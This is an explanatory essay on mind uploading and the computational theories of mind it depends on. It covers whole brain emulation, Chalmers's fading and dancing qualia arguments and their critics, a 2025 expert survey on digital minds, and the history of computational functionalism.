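# Mind uploading and the computational theories of mind it relies on

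## What is mind uploading, and what must be true for it to preserve a mind?

Mind uploading is the proposal to move or copy a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In its best-known form, engineers would record how a particular brain is organised, then write and run a program with the same organisation. Supporters expect the program to think, feel and remember as the person did, and many expect the person to go on living as the program. The idea is familiar from science fiction, but it also has a small technical literature. In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, invited neuroscientists, computing experts and others to a workshop on what uploading would require. The resulting report, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), still supplies the standard definitions.

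Even a perfect copy of a brain's organisation would be of little use to the person copied if it had no subjective experience or was someone else. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, thought that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. One reason for doubt is that experience might need a biological substrate. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini is sceptical about uploading. In "The Myth of Mind Uploading", a chapter of Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito's *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), he notes that companies already offer to freeze people's brains with the aim of uploading them one day, and he advises readers not to accept.

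### The procedures

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three procedures, of which many people expect destructive uploading to become feasible first. Technicians freeze a brain and work through it layer by layer, destroying it as they record where the neurons and other relevant components are and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model that includes an accurate simulation of how neurons behave, and run it.

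*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes how microscope images of a brain could be turned into a working model. Software traces the neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) through the images and assembles them into a three-dimensional volume. This maps the cells, but modellers must also find out how each cell functions, which they might infer from its structure or learn from other kinds of scan. They may then have to adjust the remaining parameters until the network behaves as it should.

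Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece. In the version that Chalmers calls nanotransfer, a tiny robot enters the brain, attaches to a single neuron, and learns to imitate its behaviour and connections. Once the imitation is good enough, the robot takes the neuron's place, possibly sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the skull. It then moves to another neuron, and the process repeats until no biological neurons remain. The person might be awake throughout. Piccinini calculates that replacing 100 billion neurons at one per second would take more than 3,000 years, and adds that a surgeon who replaced several at a time would only need longer operations. This is a good argument against surgery, but it is weaker against nanotransfer because Chalmers allows for more than one robot, and using more of them would shorten the process.

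Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain intact. Nanotransfer devices might study neurons without replacing them, but the main hope is a scanner that works from outside the head, like functional magnetic resonance imaging, but in enough detail to record the activity of neurons and synapses. Chalmers saw no such scanner on the horizon. If nondestructive uploading succeeded, both the person with the original brain and the program would be candidates for being the original person, so the procedure matters greatly to theories of personal identity.

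All three count as classical mind uploading as long as the brain's organisation ends up in a program on a conventional digital computer. None of them is much like uploading a file. Piccinini observes that gradual replacement need not even involve moving the mind to a separate computer.

Some proposals called mind uploading do not copy the brain's organisation. Chalmers uses "reconstructive uploading" for rebuilding a person from records such as video, writings, genetic material, medical data and the testimony of friends. He thinks a superintelligent AI might get surprisingly far with these. Paul Smart, in another chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem*, suggests capturing the stream of sensory data that shaped someone's brain and training an artificial neural network on it, in the hope that the network would learn a similar model of the world. Reconstructive uploading overlaps with classical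 uploading, because the records might include detailed brain scans, and reconstruction from those is destructive or nondestructive uploading after a delay. But if the records are letters and films, the builders must guess at the organisation of the brain that produced them.

Robert Clowes and Klaus Gärtner, also in that volume, describe a slow merger with digital devices that needs no scan. They start from the extended mind theory, which holds that a tool can become part of a person's mind if the person relies on it closely enough. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook the way other people use memory. If the theory is right, people who rely closely on their phones and online archives are already partly uploaded, and the digital part could grow. This kind of uploading depends on the theory's claim about where minds end, which classical uploading doesn't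 need because it relies instead on a claim about what brains do.

### Emulation and behaviour

Classical uploading calls for a whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings as well as its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between emulation and simulation mathematically. A system has a state x(t) at time t, inputs I and outputs O. One rule gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another gives its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). In their terms, a second system with rules F and G simulates the first if the same inputs produce the same outputs, within some tolerance, from a similar starting state. It emulates the first only if F and f are the same rule, given a one-to-one matching between the states of the two systems. A vast table listing a reply to every possible conversation might match a person's outputs without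 emulating their brain, because nothing in the table would correspond to the steps by which a brain arrives at a reply.

Linssen and Koene use weather forecasting to show why a model's inner workings matter even to someone who cares only about results. One program extrapolates from the temperature and rainfall of recent days, while another computes the movement of air currents. Both may make the same forecast for tomorrow, but the second should do better in conditions that its makers never tested, because its parts correspond to parts of the atmosphere.

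Researchers disagree about how closely an emulation must match the original brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences can grow until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore let an emulation diverge from the original, as long as it does only what the original might have done under the same noise. Piccinini asks for "precise functional equivalence", down to a person's emotions and idiosyncrasies, and thinks it is unattainable, partly because of the same chaos. The looser standard seems fairer, because a living brain is noisy too, and nobody thinks a person would have become someone else if a few neurons had fired differently.

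Sandberg and Bostrom also rank levels of success. An "individual brain emulation" shows activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills. Two higher levels are a "mind emulation", which has the subjective experiences the original brain would have produced, and a "personal identity emulation", which is a continuation of the original person. They concentrate on the lower levels and leave these higher ones unexamined. Success at the lower levels would not by itself establish whether the higher ones had been reached.

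### The ideas that bridge the gap

Most people who expect the higher rungs to follow rely on some form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role (its pattern of causes and effects) rather than its material. On this view, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that in turn tends to cause wincing, distress and efforts to make it stop. If so, creatures with very different insides could be in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that different physical states can amount to the same mental state. Substrate independence extends this idea to a whole mind, which could exist in neurons or in silicon. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) compares this to one program running on different machines.

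Functionalism is not enough for mind uploading, because the roles it describes must also be computational. A computation turns some states into others according to a rule that depends on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A clerk with a pencil can therefore carry out the same long division as an electronic calculator. Piccinini uses mousetraps to explain what is special about computation. Traps can work by springs, glue or electricity, so catching mice is multiply realisable, but every trap has to act on mice. A message, by contrast, can travel as sound, radio waves or ink and remain the same message. Piccinini calls functions that are not tied to a particular physical medium "medium independent", and computation is one of them.

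A mousetrap can be made of many materials, but a program that models one catches no mice, because catching mice requires a particular kind of physical effect. If some of the mind's functions also require such an effect, minds could exist in many materials but not in a digital computer. Computational functionalism rules this out because it holds that the roles that make up a mind are computational, so performing the right computation is enough to have the mind. This claim goes a step beyond functionalism in general. Its defenders need an argument for that step, but often they have not noticed they are taking it. Piccinini suspects that many people accept computational functionalism only because they confuse it with functionalism in general, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much of the muddle in the literature to the same confusion.

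### What has to be true

Piccinini identifies three assumptions behind uploading: that we can build a realistic computational simulation of a human brain, that the simulation would have a conscious mind like that of the brain it simulates, and that the original mind would survive in it. He thinks the first two are implausible and the third is false. But he thinks gradual replacement might in principle preserve the person, if anyone could do it.

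*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg's list of what the feasibility of whole brain emulation depends on. The philosophical items are physicalism, functionalism and non-organicism. The empirical items are computability, scale separation, detectability, and the tractability of scanning and simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom define most of these terms.

- Physicalism is the view that everything depends on the physical, so that no two things could differ mentally without differing physically. They call it convenient but not necessary.
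- Non-organicism is the assumption that modellers need to understand only the brain's components and their interactions, not the brain as a whole.
- Computability requires that a Turing machine, the mathematician's idealised digital computer, could calculate the brain's activity, or else that whatever it could not calculate makes no relevant difference to behaviour.
- Scale separation requires some level of detail, between atoms and the whole brain, below which modellers can ignore the particulars. Computers have such a level, since one can emulate their logic without modelling the electric currents. Turbulent fluids do not.

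Detectability presumably means that instruments can pick up the properties that matter, and tractability means that machines can do the work in practice. The definition of computability concerns only behaviour, so a brain could meet it without this settling whether a program that behaves the same way is conscious.

These lists divide the subject differently, and neither quite isolates the claims about computation. Five premises do so:

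- (A) The brain processes that make up the mind are computations.
- (B) Performing those computations suffices for the mind, consciousness included.
- (C) A digital computer can perform them.
- (D) A scan can recover them for one particular person.
- (E) That person survives as whatever performs them.

Suppose a scan recovers the computations in someone's brain (D) and a digital computer performs them (C). If those computations make up the mind (A), and performing them is enough to have it (B), then the computer has a conscious mind of the same kind as the person's. If the person survives as whatever performs the computations (E), that mind is the person. Someone who denies any of these premises has no reason from this argument to expect to survive uploading.

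Premise D is part of Piccinini's assumption that someone can build the simulation, and most of Sandberg's empirical conditions concern it. D also applies to gradual uploading, where the devices in the brain do the recovering. If D is false, computers might still have minds, but no scan would yield a particular person's mind.

Premise C belongs mostly to the same assumption, and the relevant conditions are computability and the tractability of simulation. But to "perform" the brain's computations, a machine must do more than simulate the brain realistically. According to Piccinini, an ordinary simulation describes the brain's successive states, and so represents its computations without carrying them out. If he is right, C also partly concerns consciousness, because a machine that only describes the right computations may not have the mind that goes with them. If C is false, a mind can't be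 uploaded to a conventional digital computer, but other hardware might still work, such as circuits built to copy the causal structure of neural circuits.

Premises A and B fall under the assumption that the simulation would be conscious, and together they make up computational functionalism. Piccinini also grants this theory for the sake of argument when he asks whether anyone could build the simulation. He does so because if thinking requires consciousness and consciousness is not computation, a simulation would fail even as a copy of someone's thinking. Premise A is a claim about what brains do, not just about how scientists can describe them. Scientists also describe the atmosphere with computational models, without supposing that the atmosphere itself computes. If A is false, a program that performed every computation in a brain would still leave out some of what makes up the mind.

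B is a version of what Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls computational sufficiency, the thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. Someone could accept A but deny B by holding that the brain thinks by computing but that experience needs something more, perhaps living tissue. The upload would then reason as the person did but feel nothing. Accepting B doesn't require believing that experience is nothing but computation. Chalmers is a dualist, who regards consciousness as something over and above the physical, but an argument about gradual replacement leads him to expect that a good enough upload would be conscious.

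Premise E is Piccinini's assumption about survival. Sandberg's list has no equivalent, because a project to emulate brains could fully succeed even if E were false. For the person being uploaded, E is the most important premise, because if it is false and the others are true, destructive uploading kills that person and creates a conscious being who remembers their life.

Anyone who objects to uploading by rejecting A or B also rejects computational functionalism. A computational functionalist accepts both but can still object by denying C, D or E. Computationalism, the view that cognition is or is explained by computation in the brain, does not include B, so a computationalist can consistently object to uploading by rejecting B.

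## How does the argument that an upload would be conscious run?

Premise B holds that performing the right computations suffices for a conscious mind. It is hard to test, because nobody can observe whether another system has experiences. Intuition doesn't settle it either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined organising the population of China so that its members interacted as neurons do, and found it bizarre to suppose that the crowd would have a mind. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as strange for 100 billion neurons to produce a mind, though they do. To move beyond these intuitions, he considers what would happen to a person's experience if engineers replaced their neurons one at a time. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rejects the resulting argument but calls it perhaps the strongest for thinking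 that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

### One neuron at a time

Chalmers argues for a principle of organisational invariance, under which systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same conscious experiences. A functional organisation is a pattern of cause and effect. Its specification gives the number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the previous states of all the parts and on inputs from outside. It also includes the rules for outputs, but not what the parts are made of.

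Two systems are functional isomorphs if they fit the same specification and are in corresponding states. Without the second condition, a sleeping twin would count as an isomorph of a waking one. A brain fits many specifications, from a crude one that describes two interacting hemispheres to detailed ones that describe single neurons or their parts. Chalmers has in mind one detailed enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably enough.

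The argument starts by supposing that the principle is false:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience entirely. Call it Robot.
2. Engineers could then, in principle, build a series of systems leading from the person to Robot. At each step they swap one more neuron for a chip with the same inputs and outputs.
3. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation, so they all behave alike and say the same things about their experiences.
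4. Along the series, consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade away or remain to the end.
5. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly.
6. It is very unlikely to fade while behaviour and thought stay the same.
7. So it probably remains to the end, which means that Robot is conscious and the supposition was wrong.

The early chips need tiny converters to turn chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and back. Once the engineers have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they can connect the chips directly, and by the end the system no longer depends on biochemistry. If other brain cells turn out to matter, the engineers replace those too.

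If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take someone from rich experience to none. An experimenter could then turn the person's whole experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Replacing the neuron in smaller pieces wouldn't avoid the problem, because at some point replacing a few molecules would end all experience. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law has a sudden jump like this. In chaotic systems a small cause can have a large effect, but the effect still passes through intermediate values.

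Mogensen describes an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez (2024) to make a sudden loss of consciousness plausible. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L tracks the number of active neurons. While L is above −1/4, H can settle at a positive value. Once L drops below that threshold, H can no longer do so and falls from about 0.7 to zero. A tiny loss of neurons could therefore end a fairly vivid experience. But Mogensen points out that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every value on the way down.

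The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise, though he hears only a distant rumble. He can still sort shades of red as well as anyone and judges that they look different to him, though he experiences many of them as the same. Joe is awake, attentive and reasoning normally, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

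In ordinary cases, unlike Joe's hypothetical one, experience fades along with function. People who are dozing off don't usually insist that they are wide awake, and a dog with poorer colour experience is also worse at telling colours apart. Chalmers acknowledges that some blind people deny being blind, but he regards their ability to form beliefs as damaged, whereas Joe's works as well as ever. He concludes that Joe's experiences are probably as vivid as Joe says.

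### Dancing qualia

Even if this argument succeeds, the chips might produce the wrong experiences. Someone with a silicon brain might see blue wherever the original person saw red. The fading argument does not rule this out, because a person halfway through such a change could still have vivid experiences and tell them apart. Such a change would be a serious defect for someone considering an upload, especially if it extended to pains and moods. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment about "qualia", the felt qualities of experience.

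Suppose the silicon isomorph does see blue where the person sees red. If the series from person to isomorph is divided into ten equal steps, at least one step must change the experience noticeably, because red and blue are too different for all ten to be unnoticeable. The systems on either side of that step differ in at most a tenth of their makeup. Now suppose the silicon version of the circuit that differs is installed in the head of the person who still has the neural one, with a switch that determines which is in use. Flipping the switch makes the apple on the desk look blue instead of red, and flipping it back makes the apple look red again.

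The person notices nothing, because noticing would require a change in how their brain functions, and the two circuits function identically. The colours "dance" before their eyes while they carry on as usual. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's predicament, since the change is abrupt and the person may be paying full attention to it. He adds that the molecules in everyone's brain are constantly changing without affecting how the brain functions. If such changes could alter experience unnoticed, everyone's qualia might already be dancing, and we couldn't dismiss that idea for the usual reason, that people would notice.

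The stages must be small, because if the switch replaced half the brain, someone could say that it created a new person, who would have no change to notice. Even with small stages, the argument can't rule out differences in experienced colour that are too slight to notice. It also doesn't directly cover differences in speed, and an emulation might run faster or slower than a brain. An experimenter can't swap a circuit into a system that runs at a different rate, but could first slow the faster system down. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone could invert experience when nothing else did.

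Chalmers uses the two thought experiments together to support organisational invariance. His 1996 book, *The Conscious Mind*, treats dancing qualia as the stronger of the two, but Mogensen notes that he later reversed the ranking. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) contends that the dancing qualia argument has a gap that nobody can close.

### From organisation to computation

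Organisational invariance is the claim that if a system is a functional isomorph of a conscious one, it has the same experiences. When Chalmers applies it to uploading, he assumes that functional isomorphs are possible on a computer, which he calls a substantive claim. If a neuron turned its inputs into outputs in a way that no program could calculate, a program could not be an isomorph of the brain. Organisational invariance might still be true, but it would not show that uploads are conscious. The argument therefore also needs premise C.

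Chalmers is a dualist, and he calls his conclusion "nonreductive functionalism". He thinks organisation brings consciousness with it as a matter of natural law, but he doesn't equate the two. On his view, a different universe might have had the organisation without the experience, since Joe's plight is conceivable. The argument also starts from the observation that some brains are conscious, which can't be derived from logic alone. Many physicalists can accept the argument too. They will disagree with Chalmers about why the law holds, but someone hoping to upload needs only that it does.

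Premise B follows from organisational invariance only with a further claim about what it takes to perform a computation. If giving the right answers is enough, the argument doesn't support B, because it concerns systems whose parts influence one another as a brain's do. If the system's parts must go through the right states because of one another, then a system that performed the brain's computations in enough detail would share the brain's organisation, and B would follow for computations of that kind.

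An ordinary computer may not seem to have the right parts, because a few processors do the work that billions of neurons do at once. Chalmers addresses this with a version of the series in which engineers replace each neuron with a tiny person who follows its rules. These people then take over one another's neurons, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. If the marks on paper still affect one another in the pattern the neurons did, he expects the experiences to survive too, though they would not belong to the person keeping the records. A processor working through its memory is in much the same position as that person. People who doubt that entries in a memory influence one another as neurons do can accept the earlier replacements without accepting this last step.

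The chips preserve everything a neuron contributes to behaviour, so the argument shows at most that this whole fine-grained pattern is enough for consciousness. It does not support the idea that a program could be conscious if it reproduced only a person's higher-level reasoning, without simulating the neurons.

With those limits, someone can support premise B without first accepting computational functionalism, but they must assume that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their own experiences. They also need a functional account of belief, or something close to it, because otherwise it isn't clear what Joe believes. Several critics attack the argument at this point.

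### What does Joe believe?

The philosopher John Searle describes a patient who realises that he is going blind as the chips go in. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he can't see it, but he hears his own voice calmly say that he can. In this version the patient still has true beliefs about his own experience, but they no longer control what his body does.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support such beliefs. Amazement and panic must make some difference to how his brain works, even if he can't express them. But his remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was enjoying the game, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are supporting the panic. So the patient has no new beliefs, unless beliefs are entirely independent of the brain. This seems right as an answer to Searle, although it assumes that a person's beliefs depend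 on how their brain functions.

A more thorough opponent could also deny that Joe keeps his beliefs. If belief needs living tissue as much as experience does, his beliefs might fade along with his experiences, leaving him with no real opinion about the uniforms that could be wrong. Chalmers says that even without a functional account of belief, it would be implausible for a change of material to give someone new beliefs, but that doesn't rule out their losing old ones. The opponent must still accept the implausible conclusion that someone who follows the game, argues about the referee and remembers the score has hardly any beliefs.

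Another objection, which Godfrey-Smith (2023) attributes to Block in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, is that inferring unchanged experience from unchanged behaviour begs the question, because whether experience has changed is what is in dispute. Mogensen reports a related criticism. Chalmers treats Joe as healthy because his brain functions as it should, but if Joe is wrong about all his experiences, his introspection is failing badly. His introspection counts as healthy only if health depends on function alone, which a biological theorist of consciousness has no reason to grant.

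The charge that the argument begs the question is too strong, because someone can accept a functional account of belief and still deny a functional account of experience. But the argument's key premise is an empirical generalisation about people's knowledge of their own experience, and it is based only on people whose brains are made of living cells. If experience depends on living cells, the generalisation should fail for Joe.

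Performing the experiment would not help much, because a functional isomorph would give the same report whether or not its experience had changed. Chalmers predicts that he would report a constant shade of red if surgeons fitted him with the switch, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, cite sensory implants and motor prostheses, which work with the nervous system without any sign that they disrupt experience. These devices mostly carry signals into or out of the nervous system, so they are weak evidence about replacing the tissue on which experience is most likely to depend.

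### Could anyone make the replacement part?

In the argument, a chip takes over a neuron's inputs and outputs and everything else carries on as before. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything very unlike a neuron could do this. Brains do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses, and the chemistry that keeps their cells alive is hard to separate from the chemistry that carries information. ATP, for instance, supplies cells with energy but also acts as a signal between them. A neuron's inputs also change the neuron itself, and so alter its later responses. Cao suggests counting those internal changes among its outputs, so a chip would have to reproduce them too.

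Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, add that each cell membrane has tens of thousands of channels sensitive to different chemicals, and that nitric oxide passes straight through membranes to act on structures inside the cell. Blood flow also makes a difference. They conclude that matching a neuron precisely would probably take another biological neuron. Simulating the chemistry in software might also be infeasible in practice. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

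Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and any change of material will alter something, such as the timing of a signal by a millisecond. He expects these differences to add up as the engineers work through the brain, and experience to change with them: "First a little, then a lot." If function changes along with experience, Joe's case is no longer so strange, because it begins to look like ordinary fading.

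Chalmers replies, as Godfrey-Smith also reports, that a chip only has to stay within the range of what the neuron might have done, so "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". This is like Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance for noise in an emulation. Godfrey-Smith answers that a close approximation is as good for a single operation but not over time, because a neuron's own activity and the body around it continually change it.

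Godfrey-Smith is probably right that an exact duplicate is too much to ask for, but the argument can work with an approximate one. Suppose Joe's speech is a few milliseconds late, and over the years his habits drift a little from what they would have been. If he could lose most of his experience with only changes as small as these, and still describe the game in vivid detail, he would be almost as badly out of touch with his experience as an exact duplicate would be. Godfrey-Smith needs the functional changes to be large enough to explain the loss. They might be, but then someone comparing Joe with his former self should eventually be able to see them. Godfrey-Smith also accepts that his criticism doesn't show that biological details matter, or that a computer of present design couldn't reproduce everything important. He doubts that one could because large-scale rhythms of electrical activity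 seem to be involved in attention and other aspects of experience, and chips that only copied signals between cells might not produce those rhythms.

Cao recognises that none of this refutes organisational invariance. If only neurons can do what neurons do, the principle remains true of any isomorphs that exist, but they will all be made of neurons. Chalmers says that practical obstacles have no bearing on the principle, and that replacement must be possible between at least some systems. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it is less help to someone hoping to be uploaded, who needs an isomorph that runs on a computer.

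Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that the replacement argument fails, but still think that consciousness can exist in very different materials. They estimate that the observable universe has produced, or will produce, at least a thousand species capable of complex communication and cooperation, and they expect the chemistry of these species to differ. They argue that it would be suspiciously lucky if only creatures made of the same materials as humans were conscious. This may be a good reason to expect conscious aliens, but it gives little support to the claim that an upload would be conscious. They grant that humanlike experience might require something very like human neurons, and they disagree with each other about whether to take consciousness in computer chips seriously.

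### Could consciousness go without fading?

Mogensen grants that engineers could build every system in the series and that conscious people are generally right about their experiences. He still thinks the last system could lack consciousness, because consciousness could disappear in some way other than suddenly or by fading.

Mogensen suggests that a conscious experience might be a particular pattern of activity across the brain, and so have to occur in brain tissue, as a bronze has to be made of bronze. If a bronze statue of Aristotle were replaced with gold a speck at a time, keeping its shape, there would at some stage be no definite answer to whether it was still a bronze. It would never become a faint bronze or a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, as the engineers replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity.

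Joe is then in a borderline state, in which it is indeterminate whether he has the full, vivid experience of the game but determinate that he has no other experience. He therefore has no experience of murky pink to be mistaken about. Later in the series, it becomes determinate that he has no experience at all. No determinately conscious person ever misjudges what they feel, and no single replacement takes someone from determinately vivid experience to determinately none.

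Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, the series must contain a last conscious system, so experience does vanish at a single step. In reply, Mogensen imagines writing the same sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until no sentence is left to read. Experience might work the same way, with what it represents remaining vivid while whatever carries it wears out. Since people mostly learn about their experiences by attending to what those experiences represent, they could easily miss the decline.

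The proposal faces a problem if the engineers replace all the visual neurons first. We would then expect Joe to lose his sight but keep his hearing, while still insisting that he could see. To avoid this, Mogensen adds that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Joe's hearing would depend on the same overall pattern as his sight, so both would become indeterminate together. Chalmers accepts a version of this holism, with caveats. Others reject it because they think activity in the visual areas can be conscious on its own. If so, such activity might never reach the systems that a person uses to report what they see. Even healthy people could then have experiences they fail to notice, which would weaken the argument against fading.

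A defender can still deny that consciousness has borderline cases, an intuition that Chalmers and many other philosophers share. Mogensen replies that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting that consciousness is sharp comes close to ruling out the biological view in advance. He also finds it hard to believe that evolution crossed a sharp line between unconscious and conscious life. His alternative lets biological theorists say that Robot would be unconscious without accepting that Joe is deluded, though it doesn't show that Robot would be unconscious. If they are right, gradual replacement could end someone's consciousness without that person ever having a faded experience to report.

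### What the 2025 survey found

Many specialists nevertheless expect computers to be capable of consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds*, by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The paper defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which would include a conscious upload.

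Sixty-six people estimated the probability that digital minds are possible in principle. Their median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%. Participants considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience. Their reasons included the gradual replacement argument, while sceptics objected that computational functionalism is probably false or that experience might need a biological basis. The median probability that anyone will ever create a digital mind was lower, at 73%.

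Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in a larger 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 70% expected conscious AI by 2100. In the 2025 survey, the median probability of digital minds by the same date was 65%. The two surveys measured different things, but they suggest that optimism about machine consciousness extends beyond people who specialise in it.

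The question about possibility was also broader than the one an uploader faces. Some participants found "in principle" ambiguous because it could mean allowed by logic or allowed by the laws of nature, and Chalmers's argument concerns the laws of nature. Someone could also be certain that digital minds are possible but doubt that any program could have a particular human's experiences.

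## What does neurocomputational functionalism claim?

The replacement argument supports premise B without starting from a theory of what minds are, but many people who expect uploads to be conscious start from the theory that a mind is a computation and the brain is one machine that can perform it. Neurocomputational functionalism is a version of this theory. It holds that a mind is the computational organisation of a nervous system, and that anything else with the same organisation has the same kind of mind. The relevant computation is whatever kind nervous systems perform, which the view leaves neuroscientists to find out. The name is rare in the literature. Most philosophers write of "computational functionalism", which can leave it unclear whether they mean computation in general or the kind that a laptop performs.

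The view combines two claims, which Piccinini states separately in *The Mind as Neural Software?*. Functionalism is the claim that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything functionally equivalent to a brain. Computationalism is the claim that this organisation is computational. Someone who accepts both is a computational functionalist. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who helped found the view in the 1960s, later admitted that he and others had conflated the two claims.

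### Putnam's machine table

*The Nature of Mental States* introduced the two claims together in 1967. In it, Putnam proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". He modelled an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a generalised Turing machine that is always in one of a finite number of states. Its "machine table" gives the probability of each next state and each motor output for every combination of state and sensory input. In an ordinary Turing machine, every probability is 0 or 1. The table serves the same purpose as the two rules in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, but it also allows for chance.

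Block's *What Is Functionalism* describes a machine with two states, S1 and S2, whose only input is "1". If it receives a 1 in S1, it outputs "Odd" and moves to S2. If it receives a 1 in S2, it outputs "Even" and moves back to S1. It therefore keeps track of whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. Being in S1 is just being in the first of two states that are related to each other, and to inputs and outputs, in this way. A set of gears or a clerk following instructions could be in S1. Putnam hypothesized that pain is a state of this sort, defined by a vastly larger table of states, inputs and outputs.

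Functionalism gave Putnam an alternative to the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The lecture notes *Putnam on identity theory* quote his argument that the brain-state theory fails if a mammal and an octopus share even one psychological state that has a different physical correlate in each. If pain is a functional state, both animals can have it despite this physical difference.

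The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes two objections that Block and Fodor raised to Putnam's version in 1972. First, a person can in principle think infinitely many thoughts, but the automaton has only finitely many states. Second, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, but nothing in the table connects the two states. Both problems arise because the automaton has a single, unstructured state at any time. Such a table would also be useless to an uploader. Even if every neuron had only two states, a table for 100 billion neurons would need 2 to the power of 100 billion states, so an emulation has to describe the brain part by part.

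Putnam compared minds with machines in 1960 but did not yet adopt computational functionalism, because he thought the mind might not be a causally closed system. Piccinini thinks Putnam was probably persuaded later by the apparent success of computational psychology and by the belief that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. That belief is a poor reason to adopt the view, because if everything computes, saying that minds compute tells us nothing specific about minds.

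### Accepting one claim without the other

Functionalism does not require a mind to compute anything. One of Fodor's early examples of functional analysis was an engine, in which the camshaft's function is to lift a valve that lets in fuel. Mechanics can explain how the engine produces power by saying what each part does and how the parts work together, without mentioning computation. But when Fodor defined functional analysis for psychology, he treated it as a list of instructions for producing behaviour, which made every functional explanation of the mind computational by definition.

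Someone could instead treat pain like the camshaft. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the example of a biological functionalist who thinks pain's role includes changing hormone levels and activating survival instincts. Pain is still a role on this view, and a creature with a different chemistry might have a state that fills it, but a program that only processed data about hormones would not be in pain.

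Critics share this confusion. Paul Churchland argued in 2005 that functionalism is false because the brain is a connectionist system (a network of many simple units) rather than a classical computer resembling a Turing machine. Piccinini points out that this argument could at most refute the claim that the brain is a classical computer. The mind might still be the brain's functional organisation even if the brain is connectionist.

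One can also be a computationalist without being a functionalist. Fodor came to hold that thinking consists of computations on sentences in an inner "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who accept this theory need not define beliefs by their causal roles. Another computationalist might think that the brain's functional organisation is computational but that how an experience feels depends on something else, such as the brain's physical composition. Piccinini argues that neural activity is a kind of computation, yet he finds it implausible that a simulated brain would be conscious.

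The difference matters when assessing objections. Piccinini's *The Resilience of Computationalism* divides these into two types. An "insufficiency objection" is that computation is not enough for some feature of the mind. If that feature is consciousness, the objection threatens premise B, but the brain may still compute. An "objection from neural realization" is that some feature of neural processes is incompatible with their being computations, which threatens premise A.

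### From Turing machines to neurons

Turing published his theory of computation in 1936, but he did not turn his machines into a model of cognition. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts took that step in 1943, according to Piccinini's short account, *The Computational Theory of Cognition*. Physiologists had recently discovered that a neuron either fires or doesn't, depending on whether its excitation reaches a threshold. McCulloch and Pitts reasoned that this makes a neuron an on-off device. Suppose two neurons connect to a third, and each adds one unit of excitation when it fires. If the third neuron has a threshold of two, it fires only when both others do, which is the logical operation AND. If its threshold is one, it fires when either of them does, which is OR. Digital computers consist of components that perform such operations, so a network of these idealised neurons is also a digital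 computing system.

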